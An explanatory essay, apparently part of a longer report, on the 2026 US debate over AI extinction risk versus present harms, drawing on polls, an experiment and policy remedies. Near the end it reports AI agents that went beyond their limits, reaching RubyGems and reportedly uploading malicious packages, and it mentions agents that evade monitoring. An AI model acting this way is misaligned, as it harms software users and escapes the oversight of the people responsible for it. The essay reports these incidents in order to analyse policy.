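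Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of language models, has called the warnings "a ploy for regulatory capture" (Goodman, 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Gebru wants courts to hold the companies liable under existing law. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, also treats the power of a few technology companies as the central problem. Bender objects to how journalists decide who counts as an expert. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* makes her point at length, complaining that interviewers believe industry insiders and label critics "sceptics".

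Later events have gone against the law professor's prediction. By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed putting government evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI had twice paused some of its own work. Altman also postponed OpenAI's share offering until 2027, citing safety, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Big Technology points out that warnings that lead to pauses are terrible marketing, though they can help the careers of the employees who give them.

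Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, adds that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment.

This is convincing evidence that the fear is sincere, but a sincere executive can still propose rules that suit the company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei means what he says but thinks all of his proposals benefit Anthropic. Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share offering.

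The race argument can also distract from present harms. Residents who complain about a data centre are more likely to hear about China than about extinction. Kevin O'Leary, an investor whose planned data centre in Utah faces strong local opposition, said on CNN that anyone who wanted China to take over American democracy and free speech should "just stop building data centers". Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* quotes him as an example of using China to justify an unpopular building programme.

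### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on individuals. Between February and June 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants read five headlines and opening lines on one of three topics: AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the style the same across topics.

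The headlines about extinction made participants rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which participants considered more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger.

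The experiments are good evidence against the claim that a frightening article makes readers stop caring about bias or jobs. They can't show what months of such articles would do. Nor can they show the effect on lawmakers or funders, because a participant can worry about two things at once, while a legislature has limited days in session and a foundation has a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction and treats the effect on institutions as an open question.

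Money is probably the smaller problem, since the $100 million a year for CAISI in the June House draft is far less than the several billion the federal government already spends on job training. Bargaining over laws is a more serious problem, because a deal like that draft, which paired safety duties with a freeze on some state laws, could leave people less protected against present harms.

### What Americans say they fear

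Polls from 2026 show widespread fear of both kinds of harm, but the share of people who fear extinction depends heavily on how the question is worded. For *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in September, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In response, 38% said "very" and 35% said "somewhat". Because the question says "could potentially", someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could honestly answer "somewhat".

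Polls that ask stricter questions find lower levels of concern. In an October poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI. More people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%) and increasing economic inequality (54%). Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of inequality and of extinction, which suggests the two worries tend to go together.

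People can also believe in a danger without voting on it. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters, completed in early June, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. The survey came before the attack on Hugging Face, so more voters may name AI now. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that messages about extinction produced no sustained public campaign, and that concern rose more when people heard about jobs, relationships and mental health. If that is still true, warnings about extinction may rally too few people to take much attention away from other concerns.

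When pollsters let people choose several priorities, they choose both keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC in the autumn that it was extremely or very important for the government to do each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China.

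In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% of respondents prioritized safe and responsible development over staying ahead of the rest of the world, while 23% prioritized staying ahead. But most respondents in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) wanted the United States to slow AI down and also to develop it faster than China. The United States could do both only if its lead is long enough or China slows down too.

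Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and left out panels that anyone can join, because their results can be badly wrong. By that standard, the CBS poll, which used YouGov's online panel, deserves less weight than the others. None of these polls can show which harm is worse, but they do undermine any claim that voters want the race to come before safety.

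### Which remedies help with what

| Measure | Harmful products now | Jobs and incomes | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits and incident reports | Help if the law covers these harms | Little effect | Help |
| Liability | Helps | Helps mainly with copyright | Helps up to a point |
| Retraining, taxes and income support | No effect | Help | No effect |
| Payment for training data | No effect | Helps some creators | Almost no effect |
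| Limits on development | Delay new harms | Delay losses and gains | Buy time |

Audits can address both concerns because an evaluator with access to a company's records can look for discrimination as well as for agents that evade monitoring. That requires a law that covers both, and evaluators who are free to criticise the company. Karpf predicts that evaluators who work inside Anthropic for a fifth of what its staff earn will end up applying for jobs there. Banks also have inspectors on site, but governments put them there and can fine the bank. He compares the voluntary arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001.

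Liability works best for harms of moderate size. A company that expects to pay for a break-in will spend money to prevent one, and the same precautions may stop something worse. But the threat of a lawsuit deters less as the potential disaster gets bigger, because no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. For the largest dangers, a government has to act before the harm happens.

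Passing measures on retraining, taxation and payments to authors first would do little to stop an AI system that had escaped. Preventing an escape would not protect workers either, because a perfectly controlled AI could still replace a bookkeeper. The race argument also does not apply equally to all of these measures. Hyams notes that a Chinese court has ruled that companies cannot replace workers with AI, so an American law to protect workers would not necessarily put the United States at a disadvantage.

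Limits on development are the hardest to judge because they delay benefits as well as harms. Amodei wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits but that "building it too fast is reckless" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*). If advanced AI would save a million lives a year, a six-month delay would mean 500,000 more deaths. Even counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.006 percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk is close to zero, or that the extra time would be wasted, should oppose the delay.

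### Can AI be decisive but not dangerous?

In September, a reporter asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. Sanger and Volz report in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that he had none, but that he worried a country that failed to "win AI" would be in "a very bad position". Whether these answers are consistent depends on how bad that position would be.

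If Trump means that China would sell more software and set more technical standards, the loss would be limited and would not justify going without rules. If he means that China could dominate the United States, he is assuming that AI could overcome a nuclear power's defences. A system able to disable another country's missile command could also do enormous damage if someone stole it, its owner misused it or it acted on its own.

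It is therefore hard for AI to be decisive without being dangerous, although it could easily be dangerous without being decisive, for instance by helping someone make a pathogen. In the break-even condition, too, a higher estimate of AI's power raises the estimated loss from a catastrophe as well as the estimated loss from a rival's lead. An advocate of racing needs a further assumption to raise only one of them.

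The usual assumption is that even very powerful AI will be easy to control. This position is coherent, and it would strengthen the race argument in one respect, because a Chinese government would be more formidable with an obedient superintelligence than with one that might turn on it. But Narayanan and Kapoor, the best-known defenders of easy control, expect AI's effects to take decades and consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent, as they explain in their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A politician who relies on their view of control therefore has to give up the claim that a six-month lead could decide the course of the century.

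The incidents of 2026 suggest that AI is hard to control, though they don't prove that control is impossible. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reports further incidents that followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also reached RubyGems, a store of code used across the software industry. Outside researchers said the agents uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages there, but OpenAI called the agents' actions benign. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, thought it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That is one researcher's impression. OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have caught the agents early, which suggests that companies can control today's models if they make the effort. Nobody knows whether the same methods would control a system strong enough to defeat a superpower.

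Making AI obedient would also not remove the dangers that come from people, because a thief or a dictator could use an obedient AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about autonomous agents doing so.

Opponents of safety rules face another difficulty if they assume that AI is easy to control. A law requiring control should then burden developers very little, so the race argument against it is weak. Developers who say the law would slow them down badly are conceding that control is hard, and they can no longer cite easy control to explain why a decisive technology would be safe.
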